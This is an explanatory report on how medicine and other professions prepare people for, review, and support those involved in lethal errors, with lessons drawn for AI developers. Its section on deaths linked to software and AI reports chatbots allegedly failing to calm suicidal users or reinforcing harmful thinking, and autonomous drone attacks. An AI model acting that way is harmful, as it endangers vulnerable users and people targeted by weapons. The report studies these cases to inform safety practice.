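# How Professions Train People to Carry Responsibility for Lethal Errors, and What AI Developers Could Adopt

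## Lethal errors at work, and why AI developers now face the question

Doctors, pilots, engineers and soldiers do work in which an ordinary mistake can kill someone. Their professions have developed ways to prepare members for that possibility, examine deaths, and deal with the person who acted last. These methods differ a good deal, and people inside each profession argue about them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because families, lawyers and regulators have begun to link deaths to their products. Software engineers have no equally settled tradition for handling it.

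### A death in Nottingham

Wayne Jowett was an 18-year-old apprentice mechanic in remission from leukaemia and near the end of his treatment. On 4 January 2001 he came to the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham, England, for chemotherapy. His prescription listed two drugs, to be given on different days. One is injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. The other, vincristine, is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the spinal fluid.

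A junior doctor with five weeks on the ward was to give the spinal injection, supervised by a registrar, a more senior trainee who was three days into his post. The registrar read parts of the label aloud, including the drug and the dose but not the route, and handed over the syringe. The junior doctor queried it. The BMJ's *Doctor's manslaughter trial halted owing to defendant's health* (2003) reports that, according to the prosecution, the registrar told him to go ahead. The registrar told police that he had mistaken the drug for methotrexate, which doctors do inject into the spine. Within fifteen minutes both men understood what they had done, but nobody could reverse it. Jowett became progressively paralysed, and his heart failed a month later.

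The hospital admitted liability and the patient's parents accepted compensation. A coroner recorded accidental death after hearing that neither doctor had any formal training in giving the drug. Both doctors faced suspension, and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, reprimanded the junior one (Gray, 2002, *Doctor on killing charge over cancer drug blunder*). The registrar retrained at another hospital in the city but was also charged with manslaughter. The judge halted his trial in July 2003 because the registrar was not well enough to continue, and he later pleaded guilty. The Independent's *Doctor admits manslaughter after error with injection killed teenager* includes the prosecutor's account of his distress on realising that the patient would almost certainly die. Researchers call health workers in that state "second victims", a term many people dislike. He got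 eight months in prison for the manslaughter and ten more for unrelated assaults, according to the Irish Examiner's *Doctor jailed for killing cancer patient*.

By then an outside inquiry had given a different account. Toft (2001), in *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, traced the death to a failure of the whole system, human and technical, and made 48 recommendations. Ward staff routinely asked the pharmacy to send both drugs together, against the hospital's rules, and the pharmacy did so. A label partly covered the warning on the vincristine syringe. The registrar was supposed to spend his first two weeks shadowing a colleague, but ward staff were unsure what that involved. Either syringe would fit the spinal needle. The list that the UK Department of Health published included proper training, separate prescription charts and a new needle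 that would not accept a syringe meant for a vein.

The coroner called the injection an accident, the inquiry called it a system failure, and the court called it a crime, though none of these conclusions was obviously wrong.

The error was also the 14th of its kind since 1985, by the BMJ's count, and 11 of those had been fatal. Prosecutors had taken four doctors to court over earlier cases, and all four were eventually cleared. The MDU's *Patient safety and a just culture* concludes that punishing doctors did nothing to prevent the next death. Doctors in Texas had described the same accident in 1978 and had suggested labelling the two drugs clearly and keeping them apart. England introduced national guidance in 2001, special connectors followed in 2009 and 2011, and as of late 2019 the country had seen no further deaths from the error.

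The MDU defends doctors who face such charges, so it has a stake in the argument, and the record is a little less clear than its account suggests. The connectors arrived eight years after the last death, so they cannot explain why there were no deaths in the years before them. The guidance and the publicity probably can, but one conviction stood in that period, and nobody can show from this history alone that it made no difference.

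### Errors, violations and the conditions behind them

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend. Some errors are slips and lapses, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step. Others are mistakes, where someone does the wrong thing believing it is right. The registrar made a mistake in this sense, because he was sure that he was holding methotrexate.

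A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. The HSE describes violations as usually well-meaning, the result of wanting to get the job done. The nurses and pharmacists who let both drugs travel in one bag were breaking a rule to spare patients inconvenience. The 1986 nuclear disaster at Chernobyl persuaded the British psychologist James Reason to distinguish violations from errors. As he recounts in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the operators there knowingly departed from safe procedure shortly before the explosions to finish a test.

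An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the illness. IHI's *Patient Safety*, a set of working definitions from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, stresses that the term implies no error or negligence. A patient who reacts badly to a first dose of penicillin has had an adverse event even if everyone did everything right. A near miss is an error or failure that could have caused harm but did not. The IHI definition is narrower and covers only events that never reach the patient. If the nurse who fetched the bag in Nottingham had noticed the second syringe and sent it back, the error would have been a near miss and would have warned the hospital without harming the patient.

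The remaining term, latent condition, comes from Reason (2000), *Human error*, probably the best-known short paper on the subject. Reason calls the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine "active failures". Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers have left in the system, sometimes years before, such as short staffing, an alarm nobody trusts, or a needle that fits the wrong syringe. He pictures the system's safeguards as a stack of Swiss cheese slices with holes that open, close and move, so that harm gets through only when the holes line up.

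Reason's model is useful in practice because nobody can predict which slip a new doctor will make, but a hospital can find and replace an unsafe needle before anyone gets hurt. In this model, the registrar's failure to check is still a failure, and Reason thinks an organisation needs a shared understanding of which acts deserve blame. He objects to ending the inquiry with the registrar.

### What some professions take for granted

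The professions this report draws on stand out because they expect good people to cause some of their accidents. Reason observes that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and he points to organisations that plan on that basis: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. Their staff assume they will make errors, train to notice and recover from them, and rehearse both familiar failures and ones nobody has yet seen. Helmreich (2000) notes in *On error management* that air accidents are rare and highly visible, and that they lead to exhaustive investigation and public reports.

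Medicine accepts the same fact less consistently. Hospital care often depends on one person treating one patient, with few of the automatic safeguards that protect an airliner from pilot error, so the risk of serious harm is constant. Yet Reason judged in 2000 that medicine still mostly blamed individuals for errors. The two doctors in Nottingham had learned neither how to give the drug nor what to do after giving it wrongly.

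The organisations that Reason admires are known for rehearsing how to catch errors, which is different from preparing people to live with having killed someone.

### Deaths linked to software and AI

The clearest example of lethal software is forty years old and involves no AI. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result, according to Fleischman. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam safe. On the new machine, AECL left much of that work to software, which a single programmer had written over several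 years with little documentation. Different parts of the program could use the same piece of memory at once, so the machine's behavior could depend on which part got there first. The Therac-20 had related faults, but they hurt nobody because the hardware caught them.

AECL carried out a safety analysis of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in 1983. The analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. AECL was just as confident when hospitals began to report injuries. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, the summer before and blamed a switch. In March a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. AECL again said this was impossible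 and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, and the software fault was discovered only after that. One more overdose followed, in Yakima, before the recall.

The overdoses, the missing interlocks and the faulty code are well established, but there is no well-established account of what AECL's managers knew and when. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The programmer left the company in 1986, and the lawsuit in which lawyers sought his testimony was settled before he testified. Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about his background, so it is not known whether anyone at AECL blamed or helped him.

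The evidence on modern AI is more scattered. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents in 2025 for cases in which someone died or nearly did. Driverless and partly self-driving cars made up the largest group that really involved AI, with well over 30 fatal accidents, most of them in Teslas. The deaths are documented, but in many cases it is unclear whether Tesla's Autopilot was on. The raw count is also a poor measure of relative safety, because some makes are more common on the road. The US road safety regulator has opened an investigation into the most advanced version of the system.

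The role of AI is less clear in military cases. Tuovinen found some 15, and in several of them a person steered the weapon remotely with no AI involved. In almost all, a human decided to fire. The possible exceptions are the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya, allegedly the first attack on people by a fully autonomous weapon, and Russia's use of KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine. Israel has used AI to identify targets in Gaza, where the number of civilian deaths is high, but Tuovinen considers it difficult to say how many of those deaths resulted from the software rather than from the decisions of the people using it.

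Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide after becoming infatuated with a chatbot character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. He had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and it never tried to calm the situation, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). His family's lawyer, Meetali Jain, estimates that about 250 people have since approached her organisation about harms they attribute to chatbots, including suicides, delusions and dependency. These reports went to a lawyer who brings such cases. They are a fair measure of how many people feel wronged, but they cannot show how often a chatbot caused the harm. Character.AI says it has settled all the claims in the families' lawsuits over injuries to minors, and a settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused a death.

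Press reports in 2025 linked OpenAI's ChatGPT to two further cases, one of a teenager who died by suicide and one of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement*, an AI-written digest of those reports, presents the chatbot's role as fact, which press reports alone cannot establish. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the cases the Bureau had raised were heartbreaking and that the company keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

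Many staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, work far from any harm their work may cause. This includes members of the safety teams, who test models for dangers, build safeguards or advise on release. The registrar in Nottingham knew of the error within a quarter of an hour, but an engineer who adjusted how a chatbot talks to lonely people may learn of a death months later, from a lawsuit, and may never find out whether the adjustment contributed to it. Hundreds of colleagues may have worked on the same product.

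### Errors nobody intended and risks somebody accepted

Lethal errors also differ in whether anyone knowingly accepted the risk. The registrar never meant to put vincristine into anyone's spine. AECL's engineers never meant to burn anyone either, but the company did choose to do without the interlocks. Such choices are not always wrong. A doctor who prescribes penicillin knows that a few patients will react badly. Suppose that an AI developer tests a model, finds that it occasionally answers a suicidal user badly, and releases it because the rate is low and the model does a lot of good. If a user then dies, the developer will have weighed that risk and accepted it on behalf of someone who, unlike most patients, had probably never heard of it.

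In practice, some errors fall between making a slip and knowingly accepting a danger, because organisations can persuade themselves that a risk does not exist. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reports that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over thirty years, someone had used a risk calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Many decision makers kept trusting the figure even after a serious event. "People seem to believe in a calculated number more than actual experience," she writes.

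Four views of what people need when their work has killed someone, or might, differ largely over how much it should matter whether the person made an honest mistake or knowingly took a risk. Some people put support first, because a person who caused a death is likely to suffer whether or not they deserve blame, and will cope and work better with help. Others want reviews that don't assign blame, because people report their mistakes only when it is safe to do so. This argument fits honest mistakes much better than risks taken knowingly. Defenders of personal accountability reply that some choices are reckless, that a named person should answer for them, and that the family has a claim to that answer. Many who favour what they call a just culture agree. People who hold the fourth view focus on the institution. They think the deepest harm, which they call moral injury, comes to conscientious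 people whose employer makes them act against their conscience, or overrules their warnings and leaves them to live with the result.

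## The case for supporting people who made a harmful error

The argument for putting support first began with doctors who wrote about their own mistakes. One of the earliest was David Hilfiker, a family doctor in rural Minnesota, whose *Facing Our Mistakes* (1984) describes how he ended a friend's wanted pregnancy. She had the usual signs of pregnancy, but four urine tests over several weeks were negative, and he decided that the embryo had died. An ultrasound would have settled the question, but it was expensive and meant a trip to Duluth, and he thought waiting would give him the answer anyway. Once she was under anaesthetic, he could feel that her uterus was bigger than it had been two days before, but he was so sure of his diagnosis that he went ahead anyway. The pathologist later confirmed that the fetus had been alive, at about eleven weeks.

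Hilfiker told the couple what he had done and answered their questions. He also went over the technical side with his partners and specialists. But he never told the couple how he felt, because he thought they had enough to bear, and he never asked them to forgive him.

Some of the mistakes Hilfiker confesses were worse than misjudgements. A young woman once stopped him in a hospital corridor to say her mother had had chest pains all night. He was hurrying to a delivery after an exhausting weekend on call. Part of him knew the mother needed to be seen at once, but he sent her to his office to wait for him. Her heart stopped there, the office had no advanced life-support equipment, and she died. He calls this "a failure of will", another doctor's phrase, and admits he had been irresponsible.

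He does not ask anyone to excuse him. His complaint is that medicine gave him no way to face what he had done. As a student he had seen serious errors only in patients sent in by outside doctors. When a hospital doctor made one, colleagues whispered about it, and weeks later experts held a conference on how to treat such a case, often without mentioning the mistake. Hilfiker thought that guilt of this kind might need confession, restitution and absolution. Doctors who could get none of these, he argued, would deny the error or blame a nurse, the patient or the laboratory. "Physicians need permission to admit errors," he wrote. An editor at the New England Journal of Medicine phoned him before publication to make sure he still wanted to go through with it, according to Scientific American's *But who will the doctor confide in?*

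*Medical error* (Wu, 2000) introduced the term "second victim" for a clinician wounded by an error. Wu regarded patients as the first victims. When he was a resident (a doctor in specialist training), another resident misread a heart tracing, and the patient needed emergency surgery late that night. Colleagues passed the story around and judged the resident incompetent, while Wu privately wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. Critics of the term object that it places the clinician alongside the patient who was harmed.

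Wu's article is a short opinion piece based mostly on what he had seen. He thought reassurance from colleagues was often grudging and hospital lawyers sometimes discouraged doctors from admitting an error. In his experience, some of the most reflective doctors suffered lasting harm. He also wrote that nurses and pharmacists had even less room to deal with their mistakes because they were lower in the hierarchy. Wu believed doctors had an ethical duty to tell the patient about an error, and he saw support from colleagues as part of what made doing so bearable.

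### Scott's six stages

Susan Scott, a nurse who manages patient safety at University of Missouri Health Care, studied what happens to these clinicians. In a 2007 staff survey reported in *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider 'second victim'* (Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues, 2009), 175 of 1,160 people (15%) said that a patient safety event in the past year had caused them problems such as anxiety, depression or doubts about their ability to do their job. Of those 175, 68% said the institution had given them no support.

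The team then interviewed 31 people for about an hour each: ten doctors, eleven nurses and ten others, including managers and therapists. The events had happened between three weeks and nearly four years earlier. Scott and colleagues define a second victim as any health worker traumatised by an unexpected adverse event, an error or an injury to a patient, so the person need not have done anything wrong. They identified six stages from the interviews.

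In the first stage, "chaos and accident response", clinicians realised that something had gone wrong and tried to work out what, often while the patient was still in danger. Many could not concentrate and asked a colleague to take over. In the second stage, "intrusive reflections", they replayed the event, wondered what they had missed and withdrew from other people.

The third stage, "restoring personal integrity", is about relationships with colleagues. Clinicians looked for someone they trusted and wondered whether anyone would trust them again. Gossip did a lot of damage at this stage. One participant wanted to confess in a staff meeting just to stop the story spreading from person to person. The first three stages can overlap.

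In the fourth stage, "enduring the inquisition", clinicians realise that the institution will react, and they start to fear for their jobs and licences. They may have to explain the event repeatedly. Some believed that American privacy law stopped them from telling even their spouse about it. In the fifth stage, "obtaining emotional first aid", they look for someone safe to talk to. About a third turned, cautiously, to family or friends. One participant had a senior doctor's attention for only a week. Another said the hospital had a policy for needle-stick injuries but none for clinicians in this situation.

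The last stage, "moving on", can end in three ways. People who drop out leave the profession, change role or move to another unit. Those who survive do their work to the expected standard but keep reliving the event. Those who thrive make something good come of it. For example, one ambulance worker went back out before the end of the shift to find out why the blood pressure readings had been so hard to get. "Dropping out" is a harsh name for some of these moves, since at least one person found changing units a great help.

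Scott and colleagues call this path "largely predictable" on thin evidence from 31 volunteers in one health system. They interviewed each volunteer once, so the order of the stages comes from the volunteers' memories, not observation, and they do not report how many people reached each ending. Martins, de Rezende and colleagues (2025), in *Second victim phenomenon*, add that not everyone passes through the stages in order and that some people get stuck. The stages are probably most useful as a guide to what may worry a colleague in the first days and what may still worry them months later.

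### How common the distress is

A 2020 meta-analysis pooled 18 studies covering 11,649 health workers involved in adverse events. For comparison, *Second victim syndrome in surgeons* (Bryan, Ketley and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 36 papers on surgeons, and *The second victim phenomenon in Japan* (Aikawa, Tomooka and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 884 health workers, about half of them nurses.

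| Symptom | 18 studies pooled in 2020 | Surgeons (Bryan and colleagues) | Japan (Aikawa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubling or recurring thoughts of the event | 81% | 55% | 48% |
| Anxiety | 76% | 56% | 54% |
| Anger | 75% (at oneself) | 17% | 26% (at oneself) |
| Regret or remorse | 72% | not pooled | 40% |
| Embarrassment or shame | 52% | 31% | 16% |
| Guilt | 51% | 54% | 49% |
| Disturbed sleep | 35% | 51% | 29% |

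In each of the three columns, about half feel guilty, but few of the other figures agree as closely. The pooled figures are also very imprecise. The pooled figure for troubling memories is 81%, with a plausible range of 46% to 95%, and the range for anxiety is 33% to 95%.

Estimates of how many health workers become second victims vary even more. Aikawa and colleagues cite a worldwide range of 10% to 58%, with more than 80% in some recent studies. A 2025 meta-analysis, *The relationship between medical error and Second Victimization symptomatology*, estimates that 40% become second victims after an error, based on 13 studies, and reports a higher risk when the patient was harmed more severely.

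Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers asked. Scott's figure of one in seven covers a single year and counts only people whose problems were personal and fairly serious. In *The aftermath of adverse events in Spanish primary care*, 72.5% of hospital staff reported the experience, but the question covered five years and included colleagues' experiences. Asking about a longer period can by itself double the figure. Martins and colleagues mention an American study of staff who did not treat patients directly, in which 13% had been affected in the past year and 27% at some point in their careers. AHRQ PSNet's *Second Victims* (2019), a US government primer, describes a survey of more than 3,000 North American doctors in which 81% reported some job-related stress linked to an event, but the events included near misses.

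Estimates of the psychological harm also depend on the measuring tool. In the studies that screened surgeons for post-traumatic stress with questionnaires, the share who might have it ranged from 0.3% to 36.2%. One Dutch team gave 292 orthopaedic surgeons a validated scale for anxiety and depression. It found depression in 4.8%, against 3% of the general population, and anxiety in 8.3%, against 6%. Yet when researchers simply ask surgeons how they felt after an adverse event, about half report sadness and more than half report anxiety. Both results can be right, because distress after an error seems to be very common and mental illness much rarer.

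Aikawa and colleagues found that 78.1% of their respondents had been affected. They had emailed 18,266 members of professional societies, some devoted to patient safety, and got usable answers from 4.8%. People who had suffered, or who cared about the subject, were surely more likely to reply. The researchers also asked about each person's most memorable incident, and in a third of cases the patient had died. The 78.1% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of Japanese health workers who are second victims.

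About 35% of respondents had recovered within a month, while 14% needed more than a year and 10% still had symptoms after that. In their work, 57% said they had overcome the event and used it to improve, 31% carried on without symptoms, 8% carried on with them, and 4% left their job. In Scott's terms, most were thriving and few had dropped out, but the survey may have missed some dropouts, because people who had left health care altogether were less likely to be on a professional society's mailing list.

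People who had only witnessed an incident were almost as likely to be affected as those directly involved (73% against 80%), though the gap was wider for guilt (40% against 52%). A good part of what researchers call the second-victim phenomenon may therefore be distress at seeing patients harmed. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues, in *Toward Constructive Change After Making a Medical Error*, think that making an error is a distinct experience that brings shame and a sense of personal failure, even when working conditions made the error likely. They found 25 studies of that experience and, at the last stage of their search, rejected 77 others that did not focus on people who had made an error.

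### Does the error cause the distress?

Most of these surveys question people only once, so they cannot show whether tiredness and unhappiness lead doctors to make mistakes or result from them. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that followed people over time.

In a 2006 study of American medical residents, West and colleagues found that residents who believed they had made an error were more distressed afterwards, and that distressed residents were more likely to report an error later. If that is right, supporting clinicians after an error could also protect their next patients. However, the residents themselves judged what counted as an error, and those who were already distressed may have been quicker to see one.

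Most of the evidence on burnout (exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of achievement caused by chronic stress at work) is relatively weak. *When Caring Hurts*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, cites research linking second-victim reactions to more burnout, more absence and a stronger wish to leave. Bryan and colleagues go further, concluding that these reactions lead surgeons to burn out and leave the profession, but most of the papers they reviewed were one-off surveys, which can't establish cause.

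Suicidal thoughts are rarer but more serious. In one South Asian survey in the same review, 10 of 658 surgeons had considered suicide after an adverse event. In Japan, 6.7% of respondents reported thoughts of hurting themselves, and the rate was about the same for people who had witnessed an incident as for those involved in one. *Repercussions of the second victim phenomenon on health care workers*, a review of longer-term effects, lists six publications that mention suicidal thinking or behaviour. These figures show that a hospital with several hundred surgeons should expect a few of them to be in danger, but not how much an error adds to the risk, because none comes with a comparison group of similar clinicians who had no such event.

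### How peer support works

Missouri responded with a peer support team called forYOU, which began work in 2007. Peer support means help from trained colleagues instead of managers or therapists. The system has three tiers.

The first tier is the clinician's own department, where supervisors learn to recognise a second victim's reaction, watch their staff after a distressing event and offer what Scott calls emotional first aid. The second tier is the forYOU team, volunteers from across the health system who work in places where such events are likely. They meet with people one to one or in groups. The third tier gives people who need more help quick access to professionals such as counsellors or psychologists.

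*Clinician Support*, by Hirschinger, Scott and Hahn-Cover, describes the team's first five years. Managers nominated volunteers for how well they dealt with people. The team started with 51 volunteers and had trained 137 by the end, and it is available at all hours, every day. Volunteers learn to recognise a colleague in trouble and talk with someone in a crisis, and they practise in simulated conversations. One-to-one meetings last 24 minutes on average, and about a third need a follow-up.

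Wu's article gives the clearest advice on what the peer should say, though he wrote it for any colleague, years before the team existed. The peer begins by asking what happened and accepts the person's own account. They ask how the person feels and is coping, and they may describe a mistake of their own so that the person feels less alone. They do not dismiss the mistake. If the patient or family does not yet know, the peer raises the need to tell them and admits how hard that will be. The peer discusses what the person could have done differently only after all this. Most hospital reviews start with that question. Wu found that doctors at morbidity and mortality conferences, the regular meetings where clinicians discuss deaths and complications, examined the medical facts and left out feelings altogether.

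People who make a harmful error seldom ask for help. Hirschinger and colleagues found that clinicians often suffer in silence or wait for someone to approach them, because asking for help still looks weak. Supervisors and peers therefore look for people who may need help, especially after events such as the death of a child or a new clinician's first patient death. AHRQ's *Care for the Caregiver Program Implementation Guide* likewise recommends that hospitals list their high-risk teams, such as ambulance crews, and check on staff during ordinary team meetings.

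Confidentiality is essential, because the people who need help are often afraid of what will happen to them. In Missouri, doctors worried most about lawsuits, and other staff about losing their licence and then their job. Peers bring up these fears themselves and can put people in touch with the hospital's risk managers. They record the kind of help given, the person's profession and a few basic details, on a form designed with the hospital's lawyers. When the team discusses cases, it removes anything that would identify the person. Staff still have to take some of this on trust, because the Office of Clinical Effectiveness, which directs the team, also manages the hospital's response when a patient is harmed, according to University of Missouri Health System's *forYOU Team*.

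In five years the Missouri team helped 1,075 people, 632 of them in group sessions. It referred 104 (9.7%) to other help, including counsellors, chaplains and risk managers. According to AHRQ PSNet, the designers expected departments to meet the needs of about 60% of affected staff, peers 30% and professionals 10%. The 9.7% does not confirm that estimate, because the team does not count people whom their own departments helped. If 60% never needed the team, the expected 10% would be a quarter of the remaining 40%. The team referred a much smaller share, perhaps because many people in the group sessions were already coping well enough.

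Only 67 of the 396 one-to-one meetings and two of the 83 group sessions followed an error. More than half of the one-to-one meetings followed unexpected outcomes for patients, and the rest followed personal or professional crises, which in the team's work ranged from a colleague's suicide to a natural disaster. The team prefers to see people alone after an error because the subject is so sensitive. Still, 67 meetings in five years is a small number for an employer of about 6,500 people. Either departments were handling most errors themselves or most people who had made one were not reaching the team.

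Johns Hopkins University, where Wu works, has a similar programme called Resilience in Stressful Events, or RISE. Martins and colleagues describe it as one of several programmes with the same three levels of support. Co-workers contact the affected person as soon as possible. Trained supporters then check whether the distress is lasting, and if it is, specialists such as psychologists or legal advisers take over.

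Clinicians seem to want this kind of help. In Japan, 76% of respondents wanted to talk through the details with a respected peer, more than wanted any other form of support. *Uncovering unmet needs in healthcare teams* (Fisher, Djerassi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors and nurses at 14 Israeli hospitals, and a colleague to talk to was again the most popular choice, at 52%. Only 37% knew that their organisation had a support system. There is much less evidence on whether such programmes help.

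### Hiding errors, practising defensively and leaving

The strongest argument for supporting clinicians who make a harmful error is that it also protects patients. Advocates say that clinicians who get no help will hide their errors, treat later patients defensively or leave, and that everyone will lose the lessons of those errors.

The claim that support makes clinicians less likely to hide errors rests mainly on testimony. Hilfiker and Wu, who were both well placed to know, describe doctors concealing their mistakes. Martins and colleagues cite Brazilian nurses who found it hard to report adverse events because they feared judgement and punishment, and a supportive colleague cannot remove that fear. Some of the silence also comes from superiors. More than a third of clinicians in Scott's research said they had been told outright not to discuss the event, according to Health Data Management's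 *Understanding the Second Victim impact can help clinicians heal after trauma*. None of these studies compared how often supported and unsupported clinicians hide errors, so the claim is a reasonable inference.

Researchers have measured defensive practice through self-reports. A quarter of the Japanese respondents said they had become defensive or overprotective. About a fifth of surgeons in the pooled studies avoided certain operations, situations or patients afterwards, and some ordered more tests. It is harder to say whether these changes are bad, because a surgeon who calls a colleague sooner may be safer, while one who turns down a risky operation that the patient needs is not.

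Most of the evidence on leaving concerns the wish to leave rather than actual departures. Around 20% of surgeons felt the urge to leave the profession or retire, but that estimate comes from only three studies and has a plausible range of 7% to 44%. In Israel, people asked whether an error had made them consider leaving gave an average answer of about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, closer to no than yes. One of the few figures for people who did leave comes from Japan, where 4% said they had left their job.

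The link between these reactions and a lack of support is the least certain part. Aikawa and colleagues found that people who felt better supported were less distressed and less inclined to leave. Support from colleagues had by far the strongest link with lower distress, and once the researchers took it into account, support from supervisors or the institution made no clear difference. This fits the case for peer support, but the researchers asked about support and distress at the same time, and people who are still suffering may remember their colleagues as less helpful than they were.

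## The case for reviewing errors without blame

Peer support helps someone who has already made an error, but it cannot remove the fear of punishment that keeps people quiet. Advocates of reviewing errors without blame want to change what happens to a person who speaks up, mostly because they want to hear about a danger before it kills someone, and the people who know about it are often the ones who have just made a mistake.

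On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in a storm. Its crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

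If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had fined the first crew, TWA's pilots would still have faced the same confusing clearance six weeks later. The next crew to make the mistake and survive would have had a good reason to keep quiet.

Lai, Horn and colleagues (2023), in *Using Morbidity and Mortality Conferences to Drive Quality Improvement and Reduce Errors*, make the same argument about medicine: "Most errors are the result of bad systems, not bad people." They are family doctors at the Mayo Clinic, and one of their own cases illustrates the point. A routine bowel examination found a mass in a woman's rectum, and the doctor took a biopsy. Around the same time, her family doctor left the practice and the clinic moved to a new records system that kept the examination report separate from the biopsy report. Several people handled her results, and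 someone told her that she had polyps and should come back in three years. Eighteen months later she had invasive cancer.

Finding and disciplining that person would not have stopped the next patient's results from arriving in two parts. The review instead proposed that the examining team confer after every procedure, use a standard template for its reports and contact the patient's own doctor directly with urgent results.

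The claim that most errors come from the system is harder to prove than it sounds. A reviewer who looks for causes in the system will nearly always find some, but a person still sent the wrong message. The case for blameless review depends only on the more modest claim that fixing the system prevents more errors than punishing the person does.

John Allspaw, an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, described in 2012 how punishing errors can lead to more of them. *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy*, a reader's summary, lists the steps. An engineer contributes to a failure, and managers punish, shame or retrain the engineer. Engineers then trust managers less and stop giving details. Managers know less about how people do the work, engineers learn less about latent conditions for failure, and errors become more likely. Allspaw counts retraining as a punishment,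 though many managers would consider it help.

Three professions have built working systems on the idea of protection from blame, and the systems differ considerably in what they protect and from whom. Whether that protection brings in more reports or saves lives is a separate question.

### The morbidity and mortality conference

Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, argued in the early twentieth century that hospitals should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and ask why if it had not. He called this the End Result System. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) credits him as the first to record and review harmful events systematically. Surgical departments began holding regular conferences on deaths and complications in the same period. Since 1983 the body that accredits American medical training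 has required every training programme to hold them.

Xiong and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of these conferences, usually called M&Ms, and found little uniformity. The meetings were mostly weekly in surgical departments and monthly in internal medicine and its branches. Some departments chose cases from complications that staff reported voluntarily, while others used a register with fixed criteria. In the traditional format, a senior resident presents the case and the senior doctors work through a list of problems, so the person explaining a death is often one of the more junior people in the room.

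*Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) provides the best evidence on what doctors used to say at these meetings. Trained physicians observed conferences at four American teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. They recorded 332 case presentations, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery, and noted whether each case involved an error and whether anyone discussed it as one.

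| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Time spent listening to invited speakers | 43.1% | 0% |
| Time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases where an error caused the adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that doctors discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Such errors that doctors traced to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

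The last two percentages for internal medicine rest on only 21 errors. Even so, the observers heard doctors discuss just ten harmful errors as errors in roughly 57 hours of internal medicine conferences, compared with 85 in about 45 hours of surgical conferences. Hilfiker's complaint that conferences left out the mistake seems to have been about half right for internal medicine.

In both specialties, conference leaders seldom said plainly that they were discussing an error, and seldom admitted to one of their own. This matters because residents learn how to talk about errors by watching others. Liu (2005) suggests that doctors neglect the subject partly because they see little open discussion of it during training.

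Conferences have changed since then. UCSF's (2003) press release about the study already included a comment that the researchers would find many of their suggestions in place if they came back. But the comparison between the specialties fits poorly with the simplest version of the no-blame argument, because surgery has a strong tradition of holding the operating surgeon personally responsible, and surgeons were much more willing to name an error. In *Improving surgery*, Russell (2021), writing as the head of a surgical department, describes how his own conference has since moved away from individual performance, so that the surgeon now counts as a "crew member" rather than the "captain".

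Lai and colleagues describe one of the reformed conferences, which their department set up in 2019 and holds four times a year. Clinicians send cases to an eight-person board of doctors, residents and other clinicians. Each member studies the case alone, considers whether it points to a system change the department could realistically make, and votes on whether to take it further. The board then goes through the events in order and looks for physical causes such as faulty equipment, human causes such as short staffing or poor training, and organisational causes such as unclear discharge summaries. Members also discuss how the event may have affected the staff involved.

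The conference takes an hour. A moderator opens with the ground rules, which include no finger-pointing. Someone close to the case, often the patient's own doctor, then spends about 25 minutes describing what happened in neutral language. Board members help nervous presenters practise beforehand. The audience and invited experts spend the next 25 minutes discussing causes and possible changes, and people can send in questions anonymously. Afterwards the board takes its recommendations to the department's leaders, who decide what is feasible and are responsible for carrying it out.

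This way of choosing cases may exclude errors that suggest no feasible change to the system, so the conference cannot show how common such errors are.

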